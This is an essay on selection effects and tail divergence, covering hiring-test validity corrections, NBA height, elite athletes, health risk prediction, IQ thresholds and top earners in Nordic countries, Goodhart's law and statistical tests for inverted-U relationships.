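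The choice of correction changes which hiring method looks best. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well selection methods predict job performance. Tests of general mental ability had a validity (correlation with performance) of 0.51 after corrections, among the highest of any method. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett (not the Sackett of the hospital survey) and three colleagues argued that such summaries had corrected far too much for range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a revised figure of 0.31 for ability tests. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, fell less, from 0.51 to 0.42, which put them first.

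The argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers usually test applicants and measure their performance after they are hired. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work there. Only predictive studies normally record the spread of scores among applicants, which researchers need to calculate u. Earlier summaries applied the average u from predictive studies to all studies, although about 80% were concurrent.

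Sackett and colleagues argue that concurrent studies rarely need much correction, because the employer hired the workers by some method other than the new test. They put the correlation between that method and the test at no more than about 0.5. Under the normal model, even hiring the top 10% by a method with that correlation leaves the SD of test scores at 89% of its original value. When nobody knows the spread among applicants, Sackett and colleagues prefer an estimate that is probably a little low to one that may be much too high.

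But a correlation can shrink substantially even when the spread shrinks only slightly. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on an interview that correlates 0.5 with a test, and the interview and test each correlate 0.3 with performance. Among the people hired, the SD of test scores is only 8% lower, but the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.30 to 0.23. Part of the loss is collider bias, because workers with low test scores did well enough in the interview to be hired, and the interview also predicts performance. Oh and colleagues similarly warn that a substantial correction can still be needed when the SD after selection is 90% or more of the SD before it.

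They also dispute that concurrent studies are less restricted. Average values of u are around 0.70 for ability tests and 0.90 for personality tests, so they see no reason to treat every test as unrestricted. They add that a large difference in restriction should have made the observed correlations higher in concurrent studies, but earlier reviews found similar correlations in the two kinds of study. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* responds that loose use of the terms makes this comparison less informative than it seems.

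The size of the correction depends heavily on u. The revised 0.31 allows for errors in the performance ratings but not for range restriction. The Case II formula would raise it to 0.34 with a u of 0.90 and to 0.42 with a u of 0.70. These figures are rough, because few employers hire on an ability test alone, but they show that the two sides could agree on the algebra and still disagree on how useful the test is.

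The two sides disagree more about the numbers than about the principle. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's team endorse corrections when the necessary information about applicants is available. When it isn't, Oh and colleagues would use the spread of scores among applicants nationally, reduced by about 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike. Steel and Fariborzi found in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (2024) that using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools leads to overcorrection.

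*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared existing customers with unselected applicants in samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people from two large financial institutions. The same assessment predicted the outcome about equally well in both groups, so the usual corrections would probably have overestimated its validity among applicants. Because the study tested consumers rather than employees, it is only indirect evidence about hiring.

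Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with selection. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which put the validity of ability tests at only 0.23, and suggest that modern jobs depend more on teamwork. The result also depends on how researchers measure performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reanalysed older data without correcting for range restriction. The average validity was 0.49 when workers did job tasks under observation, but 0.27 when supervisors rated them. Sackett and colleagues had pointed out that observed tasks measure what workers can do at their best, not what they do from day to day, and that each employer has to decide which to select for. Several of the critics restated their case for ability tests in a joint paper, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues,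 2025).

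## Examples from sport and health

Lewis's first example is the National Basketball Association (NBA), the North American professional league, whose teams choose players for both height and skill. The average player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. That is more than three standard deviations above the median American man, not within a couple as Lewis says, and only about 1 man in 2,000 is taller. *Why the tails come apart* is still right that thousands of taller men don't play in the league, since some 15,000 of the roughly 32 million American men of playing age are over 6'7".

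### Height in professional basketball

Heights in the league ranged from 5'8" to 7'4" in the 2024–25 season, according to Sports Illustrated. Their standard deviation is about 3.5 inches, slightly more than among American men in general. The tallest player, Zach Edey, averaged 9.2 points a game in his first season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, who is 6'6", averaged 32.7 and was named most valuable player. The tallest player was not the best, as the literal version of Lewis's observation predicts.

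Very tall men are nevertheless far more likely than other men to reach the NBA. FanSided (2017) estimated that about 250 American men aged 19 to 35 are at least 6'10" and about 19% of them are on an NBA roster. Marginal Revolution's *What percentage of 7-footers are in the NBA?* (2012) quotes an estimate of 17% for American seven-footers aged 20 to 40, compared with 0.07% for men between 6'6" and 6'8".

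These percentages are rough, because nobody has counted the seven-footers. The 17% is based on an estimate of just under 70 of them, which would put about a dozen in the league. But extending the bell curve behind FanSided's figure to seven feet gives only about a dozen such men in the country, so nearly all of them would be NBA players. Either way, a man's chance of playing rises steeply with height. If great height makes players less agile, as Lewis suggested it might, the effect is too small to cancel the advantage.

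One of Lewis's readers judged that the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest Americans of playing age would be about as good as the ten best among the next 100,000. On the same bell curve, the first group is taller than about 6'9" and the second is between about 6'5" and 6'9", so the average NBA player falls in the second group. This is consistent with extreme height helping a lot even though most NBA players are not extremely tall.

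Height seems to matter much less among players already in the NBA. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, cite studies that found trivial and sometimes negative correlations between professional players' height and performance, and present this as a prominent example of range restriction. But heights vary at least as much in the NBA as in the general population, so a narrow range of heights can't be the whole explanation.

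The way players get into the league explains more. FanSided reasons that a man of 6'10" has to be in the top 19% of his height group for combined skill and athleticism to get in. By the same reasoning, a man of 6'7" has to be in the top 0.07%. The shorter players who get in are therefore exceptional in other ways, which hides much of the benefit of height. Allen Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* describes the same selection effect for height and jumping ability, which are unrelated in the general population but related among elite athletes.

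Results by position fit this account. *Body Height of Elite Basketball Players*, a study of World Cup teams, concludes that among equally skilled guards and small forwards, the taller ones perform better. Among power forwards and centres, whom teams typically choose for their height, those with more skill and knowledge of the game do better.

Evidence from the NBA Draft Combine, where the league tests its prospects, is mixed. *A Systematic Review on Fitness Testing in Adult Male Basketball Players* reports that height and wingspan measured there predict later performance in the league. *The Athletic Intelligence Quotient and performance in the National Basketball Association* calls the research inconsistent. One study it cites found only low to moderate correlations between the physical tests and first-season performance. The highest were those of upper-body strength with rebounds and with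 blocked shots.

### Fast serves and tennis rankings

Lewis also claimed, without giving data, that the players with the fastest serves ever recorded were not the best of their time. The records mostly support this. Sam Groth, whose 2012 serve of 263 km/h is the fastest on most lists, never ranked higher than 53rd in singles. John Isner served at 253 km/h in 2016 and peaked at 8th, and Ivo Karlović served at 251 km/h in 2011 and peaked at 14th. Andy Roddick is an exception. He set the record that Karlović broke in 2004, and had been world number one earlier that year.

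The serve-speed records support only the literal claim about top scorers. A handful of record holders are too few to show how strongly serve speed correlates with ranking, or whether the correlation weakens near the top. A player's fastest serve is also a noisy measure of how well they serve, because it is a single shot and not every match has a speed gun. Filtering probably contributes too, because a player with a huge serve can make a living on the tour with weaker returns than other players could.

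### Junior and adult champions

The best evidence from sport compares the same people at two ages. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who reached international level in sport, science, music or chess. For Olympic sports, it draws on a meta-analysis of about 30,000 athletes followed forward from their junior years and about 21,000 traced back from their senior years. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of those who competed internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors.

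Güllich and colleagues describe the two groups as nearly 90% different. They give similar figures for British students at school and university, and for chess, where they compared the world's top ten players under 14 with the adult top ten.

The 90% figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because it is the percentage of people in either group who are not in both. Two groups of equal size that share half their members would count as 67% different. Groups of unequal size would count as partly different even if the smaller were entirely inside the larger. The review compares the top 1% of children on cognitive tests with the top 5% of earners, and these groups would count as 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner.

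The review also reports that the odds of competing internationally as a senior are 49 times as high for athletes who did so as juniors as for other young athletes. This is compatible with the low overlap because more than 99% of young athletes never compete internationally as juniors, so even a small success rate among them produces most of the adult elite.

A bivariate normal distribution can reproduce all these figures. If just under 1% of athletes compete internationally as juniors and about 0.6% as seniors, a correlation of about 0.67 between junior and senior performance gives the 82%, the 72% and the odds ratio of 49. The correlation is approximate, since the figures come from different samples, but it shows that what Güllich and colleagues call two "largely discrete populations" can arise from a strong, ordinary relationship. Differences in how early children mature physically are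 presumably one reason the correlation isn't higher, since they affect junior results more than senior ones.

The review's other main finding, which is harder to explain, is that among very good adults, the best had tended to do worse when young. In one analysis, 508 world-class athletes had been behind 420 national-class athletes in their early years. Future Nobel laureates had likewise been behind nominees who never won. Adult chess players ranked in the world's top three had ratings 48 points above those of players ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14. The chess comparison includes only 24 people. World-class athletes had also practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes.

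Güllich and colleagues argue that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean can explain the negative slope, since neither would turn a positive relationship into a negative one. They are right under the normal model. Their critics instead attribute the slope to collider bias, which can reverse the sign of a relationship. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the possibility by noting that short players seem to do well in the NBA. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection".

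The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* develops the criticism with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's apparent effect, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Short versions of this criticism don't explain why the relationship would reverse. If early and adult performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, selecting people on adult performance alone would weaken the relationship but not reverse it. For it to reverse, the selection must also favour people who did well early, or the relationship must have some other shape.

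Sports federations give successful juniors coaching, money and squad places, which may keep many of them in the sport until they reach national level. Less successful juniors might carry on only if they were improving fast. The national-class group would then contain many former junior stars who had stopped improving, so the world-class group could look worse at age 15 by comparison.

The spread of outcomes could also differ. Suppose there are equal numbers of early and late specialists, and the early ones average half an SD better as adults but vary less, with an SD of 0.8 instead of 1. Early specialists would outnumber late ones above any cutoff less than 2.5 SD over the late specialists' average, but not above higher cutoffs, where late specialists would be more common. The reversal would then be real, and if the timing itself caused the difference, a child who cared only about winning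 a world title might do better to specialize late. Telling these explanations apart requires records of everyone who started, including those who quit.

### High-risk groups and where disease arises

Doctors face a similar problem when they look for the people most likely to fall ill. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which is more common in babies of older mothers. Mothers aged 40 or over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30, but they had only about 1% of all births. They had 13% of the babies with the condition, while mothers under 30 had half of them.

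The risk keeps rising with age, but there are too few of the oldest mothers for them to have most of the affected babies. This is the same effect of group size as in Lewis's toy model of wealth. Measurement error doesn't explain this, since hospitals know mothers' ages.

Genetic risk scores have the same limitation. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate someone's inherited risk of a disease. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani et al., 2023) examined 926 published scores for 310 diseases. When the cutoff was set so that 5% of the people who stayed healthy would score above it, a typical score identified only 11% of those who developed the disease.

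Suppose the disease affects 100 people in every 1,000. The score would flag 11 of them and miss 89, and it would also flag 45 of the 900 who stay healthy. If scores are normally distributed in both groups, these rates imply that people who develop the disease score on average only about 0.4 SD higher than those who don't.

Measurement error explains part of this, because researchers can estimate each variant's effect only imprecisely. Larger genetic studies should reduce that error, but even a perfect measure of inherited risk would leave out diet, smoking, infections and luck. The score can still be useful for deciding whom to examine first, though it is much less useful for finding most future patients.

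### The costliest patients

A small share of patients accounts for much of what a health system spends, so insurers and hospitals have often tried to save money by concentrating on them. But many of these patients will not be so expensive the next year. *The Concentration and Persistence in the Level of Health Expenditures over Time* (Cohen and Yu, 2012) tracked Americans' health spending from 2008 to 2009. The costliest 1% in 2008 accounted for about a fifth of all spending, but only 20% of them were in the top 1% again in 2009. Of the top 5%, 38% stayed there.

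A normal copula with a correlation of 0.69 would match the second figure, but it predicts that about 26% of the top 1% would stay there, when only 20% did. The very highest costs persist a little less than predicted, perhaps because many of them come from a single operation or a long stay in intensive care.

Turnover among the heaviest users of hospitals can make a useless programme look successful. In Camden, New Jersey, a coalition of health providers became well known for sending teams of nurses, social workers and community health workers to help these patients after they went home. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein et al., 2020) reports a randomized trial of the programme with 800 patients. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme had returned, compared with 61.7% of those who received usual care.

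Without a control group, the programme would have looked very successful. Every patient had been in hospital in the six months before enrolment, because the trial required it. In the six months after enrolment, the share with an admission fell by 38 percentage points among patients in the programme and by about as much in the control group.

The trial is a clear case of regression to the mean. Enrolling patients in hospital, often at the worst point of an illness, strengthened the effect, because some improvement was then likely whatever anyone did. But the regression was far from complete, since more than six in ten were back in hospital within six months. Heavy past use of care was still a good sign of who would need it again.

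## Intelligence, income and achievement at the very top

Many people think that intelligence helps only up to a point. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis. In its usual form, people with IQs above 120 achieve no more on average than people at 120. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so 120 is 1.33 SD above average, and about 9% of people score higher.

The hypothesis that extra IQ points stop helping above some threshold is easy to confuse with the tails coming apart, which happens even if every extra point helps equally. Suppose intelligence and achievement follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. In a population of a million, the highest IQ averages about 173, but the highest achiever's IQ averages only about 136. If extra points stopped helping at 120, that second average would drop to about 120. Either way, the highest achiever's IQ would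 vary by about ten points from one such population to the next, so an eminent scientist with an IQ of 125 is no evidence for a threshold.

Testing the hypothesis requires many people who are all well above the supposed threshold. If the most able of them still achieve more than the rest, the hypothesis is wrong.

### Children in the top 1%

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of 135 or more. None of them won a Nobel Prize. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review article, notes that some scholars take Terman's group as a sign that high ability does not guarantee eminence.

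That is true, but it is weak evidence about a threshold. Suppose that 1 person in 500,000 wins a Nobel Prize in science and that every winner comes from the top 1% in intelligence. Only 1 in 5,000 of the top 1% would win, and a group of 1,500 of them would have a 74% chance of containing no winners. Comparing gifted children with everyone else also can't show whether differences among the gifted matter.

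The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the early 1970s, makes that second comparison. Its researchers needed a hard test, because if most of the children get nearly every question right, the test can't separate the very able from the exceptionally able, and later differences in achievement will seem unrelated to ability. They therefore gave children of 13 or younger the SAT, a university admission test designed for 17- and 18-year-olds. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that a maths score of 500 put a child of that age in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. If the same children had first taken the test at 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have scored near the top of the scale.

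Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their combined maths and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%. If ability made no difference above an IQ of 120, the quarters would have done equally well. Even the bottom quarter were well ahead of the general population, in which fewer than 2% have doctorates and about 1% have patents.

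The expected differences in such a study are small in absolute terms. Under a normal distribution, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% are about 11 IQ points apart on average. If ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.3, about 7% of the top quarter and 4.5% of the bottom quarter would achieve something that 1% of the population achieves. With 575 people in each quarter, that is about 41 people against 26. A study of a hundred gifted children could easily miss this difference.

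Two other groups, 320 participants in the precocious-youth study and 259 in a similar programme at Duke University, scored higher still, in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning. By midlife, 44% of the first group and 37% of the second had doctorates, 15% and 9% had patents, and 7.5% and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Among earlier participants from the top 1% in maths, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, even though they were about a decade further into their careers. The 4.1% figure comes from a paper quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who took part in the study as a child.

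If the correlation were about 0.3, with the same slope all the way up, 12% of the top 1 in 10,000 would have a patent, which is between the two observed figures. Most people in this group still have none, and because the group is so small, only about one patent holder in a thousand comes from it.

The writer Erik Hoel objects that the study was not purely observational. According to a reader's comment on a newsletter post by Stewart-Williams, Hoel points out that 95% of the participants in one of the study's papers had some form of academic acceleration, such as taking courses early. This weakens comparisons with the general population, since some of the participants' advantage may come from the extra schooling. It matters less for comparisons among participants, unless the highest scorers also got more help. Lubinski and Benbow cite similar findings from analyses that controlled for education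 and the quality of the university attended.

Part of the remaining variation comes from differences in specific abilities that don't show up in a total score. Some participants in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths were only around the cutoff for the top 1% in verbal reasoning. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) conclude in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their pattern of abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. Lubinski and Benbow report that, in a group of 563, maths and verbal scores at age 13 explained 10.5% of the variance in the kind of creative work participants had produced by age 48. Adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18%.

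### Evidence from whole populations

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a threshold above which higher ability scores stop helping. They used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Ability in youth was positively related to most later outcomes in education, work, health and social life. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, only 0.001 more of the variance, and they found no such threshold.

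The 0.001 is less decisive than it looks. Suppose that ability explains 10% of the variance in some outcome and that its effect stops completely at an IQ of 120. A straight line would capture nearly all of that effect, because 91% of people are below the threshold. A line that bends at 120 would increase the proportion of variance explained by only about 0.003. The sample is large enough to test for a threshold at 120, since more than 4,000 of its members should be above that level. But fewer than 500 should be in the top 1%, so the precocious-youth study is better evidence for that range.

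Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, reached a similar conclusion when it compared people with low, average and high IQs. Intelligence was related to most outcomes about equally strongly in all three groups, except for a score for being a good employee. Czerwinski (2025) warns that questionnaires may not measure the same thing in people of different intelligence, which could make a relationship look curved when it isn't or hide a real curve. This is a serious problem for self-reported outcomes such as mental health, but not for patents or doctorates.

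### The threshold for creativity

In a separate version of the hypothesis, intelligence and creativity rise together up to a certain IQ, again often 120, and the relationship then disappears or even becomes negative. Towers's twisted pear illustrates this claim. According to *Developmental Histories*, some scholars use it to explain anecdotes about highly creative people who were not especially intelligent, though such people will appear whenever the correlation is imperfect.

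Comparing the correlation below an IQ of 120 with the correlation above it is the simplest test for a threshold, but range restriction makes it misleading. If the correlation in the whole population is 0.3 and the relationship is linear, the correlation will be about 0.26 among people below 120 and only 0.13 among those above. In a representative sample of 300, about 27 people would be above 120, far too few to distinguish 0.13 from zero. Researchers could therefore find a significant correlation below 120 and none above it even when no threshold exists. Comparing slopes avoids this bias but still requires a large sample.

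The answer may also depend on what counts as creativity. A psychologist might ask people for unusual uses for a brick, or count their patents and books. Originality on a short test could level off at a moderate IQ while creative achievement, which often requires years of technical training, continues to rise. The patents and publications of the precocious youth are evidence against a threshold for achievement. *Developmental Histories* adds that a meta-analysis by Karwowski and colleagues left out gifted students, whose results would matter most here.

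### How able the highest earners are

The strongest apparent evidence for a threshold comes from Sweden, where nearly all men used to take an ability test for military service. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the scores of 59,000 men to their later wages and occupations. Average ability rose steeply with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

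The top 1% contains only about 600 men, so their average score has a standard error of about 0.04 SD. Chance could explain the slight drop at the very top, but not the plateau, which is too large.

Keuschnigg and colleagues inferred that extreme success "is more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The Swedish study measured how ability varies with earnings, while the precocious-youth study measured how achievement varies with ability. One relationship can level off when the other doesn't, so the Swedish result doesn't show that earnings stop rising with intelligence above an IQ of 115.

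The earlier example of a normal goal and a Student t error with ν = 3 shows how this can happen. Suppose ability is the goal, luck is the error, and earnings, on some scale, are their sum. Each extra point of ability then adds one point of earnings, so there is no threshold. Yet average ability peaks at about 1 SD above the mean, around the 97th percentile of earnings, and then falls, which is close to the Swedish pattern. A real threshold at an IQ of 120, combined with normally distributed luck, would instead make average ability level off at an IQ of about 127, well above the Swedish figure.

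Luck could acquire a heavy tail by compounding. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people gain little from this because they would have succeeded anyway. Moderately skilled people can gain a great deal, and there are many more of them, so the longest runs of success come mostly from those of them who were lucky early. Luck could therefore produce a plateau, but the model doesn't establish that it caused the one in Sweden.

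Other Swedish data, by contrast, suggest that higher ability continues to bring higher pay in Sweden also. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes an analysis by Lindqvist and colleagues that grouped military enlistees by test score. Earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers, and at similar rates in all the other groups.

### Finland and Norway

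The plateau has not appeared in neighbouring countries. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with about 350,000 Finnish men, measuring earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar for the bottom 90% of earners, but in the top 10% the Swedish curve flattened while the Finnish one steepened.

Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then added Norway in *Steeper at the Top*. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners in the two countries scored on average 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored only about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%.

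The steeper curve does not fully support the blog post's title. The researchers plotted ability against earnings percentiles, which are much further apart in SDs at the top. In a normal distribution, the gap between the top two percentiles is about 20 times the gap between two neighbouring percentiles in the middle. A linear relationship therefore looks steeper at the top of such a graph. In Finland, the average man in the top percentile of earnings was at the 80th percentile in ability, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 60th for men at the 80th. A bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.43 would give 80, 66 and 60.

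The spread of scores is better evidence that ability and earnings are more closely linked at the top. Among Finnish men at each earnings level in the lower half of the distribution, the middle half of ability scores spanned about 1.5 SD. Among the highest earners, it spanned only 0.9 SD. With the same correlation of 0.43, the normal model predicts 1.2 SD at every level. Almost no top earners in either country had very low scores, while some men with high scores earned very little. Terviö suspects that many of the men with earnings near zero would otherwise have earned more, but were ill, for example, or had moved abroad without registering it. The narrow spread at the top could be partly due to the limits of the test, if the most able men scored close to full marks.

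It is still unclear why Sweden is different. A test ceiling could explain it, since the Swedish study used a nine-point scale whose top score was only about 1.8 SD above the mean. But Terviö found no plateau in Finland on a similar scale, and using a much finer one made little difference. The Finnish wage data also replaced the highest wages with a single lower figure, which should have flattened the curve.

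persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, a blog post, suggests that the Swedish study caught men earlier in their careers, when ability has had less time to affect their pay. The main Swedish results can't be explained this way, because they cover the same ages as the Finnish ones. The blogger does point out that in the Swedish charts for men 20 years into their careers, average ability seems to keep rising slowly above the 90th percentile of earnings.

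Terviö offers two other possible explanations. High earners can sometimes take their income as capital gains instead of wages, and Sweden and Finland may record this differently. The timing of the test also differed. Swedish men took it before military service and Finnish men after starting theirs, so some future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard. Terviö considers neither explanation established and calls the difference a mystery.

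American research on leaders seems to contradict the Swedish results even more sharply. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* estimates that about half of American leaders are in the top 1% in ability, 50 times their share of the population. The share ranged from 21% of members of the House of Representatives to 90% of academics who attended the World Economic Forum in Davos. But the researchers inferred ability from education instead of testing the leaders, counting anyone who had attended a university with sufficiently high average scores. Some graduates score well below their university's average, and a degree from a famous university can help someone's career regardless of ability, so the estimate partly measures the advantages that Keuschnigg and colleagues wanted to separate from intelligence.

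## Telling ordinary divergence from a relationship that changes at the extremes

The plateau in ability among Sweden's top earners could mean that luck dominates the highest incomes, or that extra ability stops raising pay. The same two explanations are possible whenever different people have the highest X and the highest Y. The relationship between X and Y may be the same over the whole range, with other causes of Y producing the divergence, or it may flatten, reverse or become noisier at high X.

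The two explanations lead to different advice. If Y keeps rising with X, the person with the highest X is still the best bet. Someone else probably has a higher Y, but as *Why the tails come apart* points out, nobody knows who. If Y instead starts to fall when X is very high, the person with the highest X may be a bad choice.

### A rule that reverses out of sight

Suppose X is normally distributed, in SDs from its average, and

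Y = 0.6X − 0.1X² + noise

With a noise variance of 0.62, Y has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with X. The table compares the average Y under this rule with the straight line that best fits the same population and with the curve 1.8(1 − e^(−X/3)), which levels off but never falls.

| X | Average Y under the rule | Best straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
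| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| +2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| +3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| +4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| +6 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Average Y rises with X past +2, a score that 98% of people fall below, then peaks at +3 and is back to zero at +6. The X² term accounts for only 2% of the variance in Y, compared with 36% for the straight line. In a sample of 147, the size of the strength study, a standard test would detect the curve only a little more than half the time.

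With 1,000 people the test would almost certainly detect the bend, but the curve might level off rather than turn down. An analyst who fitted both the quadratic and the levelling curve to those 1,000 people and kept the better fit would choose correctly only about seven times in ten. On average, only one or two of the 1,000 are beyond the peak.

Whether the reversal matters depends on the size of the group. The top scorer on X among 1,000 people averages 3.24 SD, just past the peak, so choosing that person is close to ideal. Among a million, the top scorer averages 4.86 SD and has an expected Y of 0.55, about the same as someone at +1.1 SD on X. Among ten billion, the top scorer's expected Y is slightly below the average person's.

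### The Goodhart taxonomy

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, divided the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds. Most of the examples involve height as a proxy for basketball ability:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The tallest player is therefore rarely the best.
- Extremal Goodhart: extreme values of the proxy occur under conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
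- Causal Goodhart: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people tend to be good at basketball and start practising. Here height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy, and practice improves only the skill.
- Adversarial Goodhart: people who know about the proxy exploit it, as when players lie about their height.

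Only the first two can arise from selection alone. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits extremal Goodhart further, into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, a simplified rule fits the ordinary range but leaves out terms that matter beyond it, as the straight line in the quadratic example leaves out the X² term. In a change of regime, a different process takes over. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the same reading then goes with more damage.

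Manheim and Garrabrant give "tails come apart" as another name for regressional Goodhart. The label fits Lewis's toy model, in which the tails diverge even though there are no hidden trade-offs. Under the bivariate normal, stricter selection on a positively correlated proxy always raises the expected value of the goal. The claim that strict selection will backfire, which people often cite the phrase to support, is about extremal Goodhart and needs separate evidence. Manheim and Garrabrant blur this distinction when they define every Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, since that relationship need not change in the regressional case.

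Garrabrant gives an example that changes only the extremes of a bivariate normal distribution, by removing every point outside a large circle as if such combinations were impossible. With a correlation of 0.5 and a radius of 5 SD, this removes fewer than 1 point in 10,000, so the correlation hardly changes. The expected goal value rises to about 1.8 SD when the proxy is near 4 SD, then falls to zero at 5 SD, because the only possible point there has an average goal value.

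Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy score when only regressional Goodhart is present. This works for normal errors but not for all errors. In the earlier example of a normal goal and a Student t error, the highest score is a poor choice, yet the case seems regressional because the proxy is still the goal plus an independent error. So even if the goal produces the proxy by the same rule at every level, the rule for predicting the goal from the proxy can change.

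### Tests for a reversal

Researchers usually look for a reversal by adding an X² term to a regression. If the coefficients on X and X² are b₁ and b₂, the fitted curve turns at −b₁/(2b₂). They commonly take a significant negative b₂ and a turning point within the data as evidence of an inverted U.

Fitting a quadratic can find a reversal that doesn't exist. Suppose Y is the logarithm of X, so Y always rises with X, and X is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The best-fitting quadratic turns down at 80% of that maximum. More data would only make the false reversal more statistically significant. Simonsohn (2017) reports in *Two-lines* that the false-positive rate can reach 100% under realistic conditions.

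Simonsohn (2025) explains why in *Bending Over Backwards*, using a study that claimed workers are most creative when they use AI moderately. The study compared 188 workers' ratings of their own AI use, on a scale from 1 to 7, with their supervisors' ratings of their creativity. About 38% of the workers scored below 2 on AI use, and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. Creativity rose steeply at the low end and then flattened. A quadratic can't rise steeply and then stay flat, so it fitted the many low scores well but turned down among the few high ones. When Simonsohn dropped the workers who scored below 2, the inverted U disappeared, although all the high scorers were still in the data.

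Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to low values of X and another to high values. The test finds a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and both are statistically significant. The Robin Hood procedure sets the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line, which weakens the stronger one. The test found no significant reversal in the AI study (p = 0.81).

The two-line test avoids assuming a particular curve, but it needs many observations past the peak. In the quadratic example, the upper line slopes down on average only if the breakpoint is above about +2.4 SD, and fewer than 1% of people are above that point. With the best breakpoint, the test would still need about 2.5 million people to have a 50% chance of confirming the reversal, though a few hundred would be enough to detect the curvature. Failing to find a reversal with this test is therefore weak evidence against one that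 starts near the edge of the data.

Changes in the noise are a separate problem. Suppose average Y is 0.6X throughout, but the SD of the noise grows from 0.8 at X = +2 to 2.4 at X = +4. The average Y doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, but the chance of a Y below zero also rises, from 7% to 16%. The highest X still gives the highest average Y, but someone who most wants to avoid a bad result might do better with a lower X.

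Quantile regression can show whether the noise in Y changes with X. It fits separate lines for chosen percentiles of Y at each X, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, instead of one line for the average. The lines are parallel if the noise is constant and spread apart if it grows. The outer lines are hard to estimate where data are thin. In a sample of 1,000, only about 23 people are above +2 SD on X, so the 90th percentile there depends on two or three of them. A weaker correlation at high X doesn't by itself show that the noise grows, because range restriction can also cause it.

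Unequal noise can also cause false positives in the two-line test. A reader, Yair Heller, showed Simonsohn a case in which the flat part of the curve was noisier than the rest and the false-positive rate rose to about 20%. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow the noise to vary.

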